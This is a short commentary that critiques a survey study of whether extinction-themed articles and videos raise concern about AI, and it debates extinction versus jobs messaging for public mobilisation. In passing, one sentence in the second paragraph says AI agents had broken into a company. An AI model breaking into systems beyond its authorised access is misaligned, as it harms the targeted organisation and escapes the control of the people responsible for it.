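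*Paper Summary* reports on 500 American and Dutch participants, surveyed in ten groups of 50. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, looked at an article or a video, and estimated it again. The study concludes that such items can raise awareness, but its way of counting favours that conclusion. It counted anyone whose estimate rose as affected, and grouped those whose estimate fell with those who hadn't changed. Suppose that in a group of 50, 15 people guess a little higher the second time and 15 a little lower, because they can't remember their first answer. The study would report that the article had raised awareness in 30 percent of them, although the average hadn't moved. People who have just watched a video about extinction may also guess what the researcher hopes to hear and answer accordingly.

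The two sides are partly measuring different things. Someone can find an article about extinction convincing, and support a pause when asked, but still say a message about children is the most likely to make her write to her representative. The rise in opposition to data centres supports the view that people mobilise around things that are near and concrete. But the claim that extinction warnings have been tried and have failed dates from November 2025, before AI agents had broken into a company and before the wave of warnings from inside the laboratories. By September 2026, 55 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be good, and 13 percent that it would be bad. Answering a poll takes little effort, though, so these results don't show that people have mobilised. Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to receive extinction messages,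 jobs messages or nothing, and counting how many in each group write to a politician.
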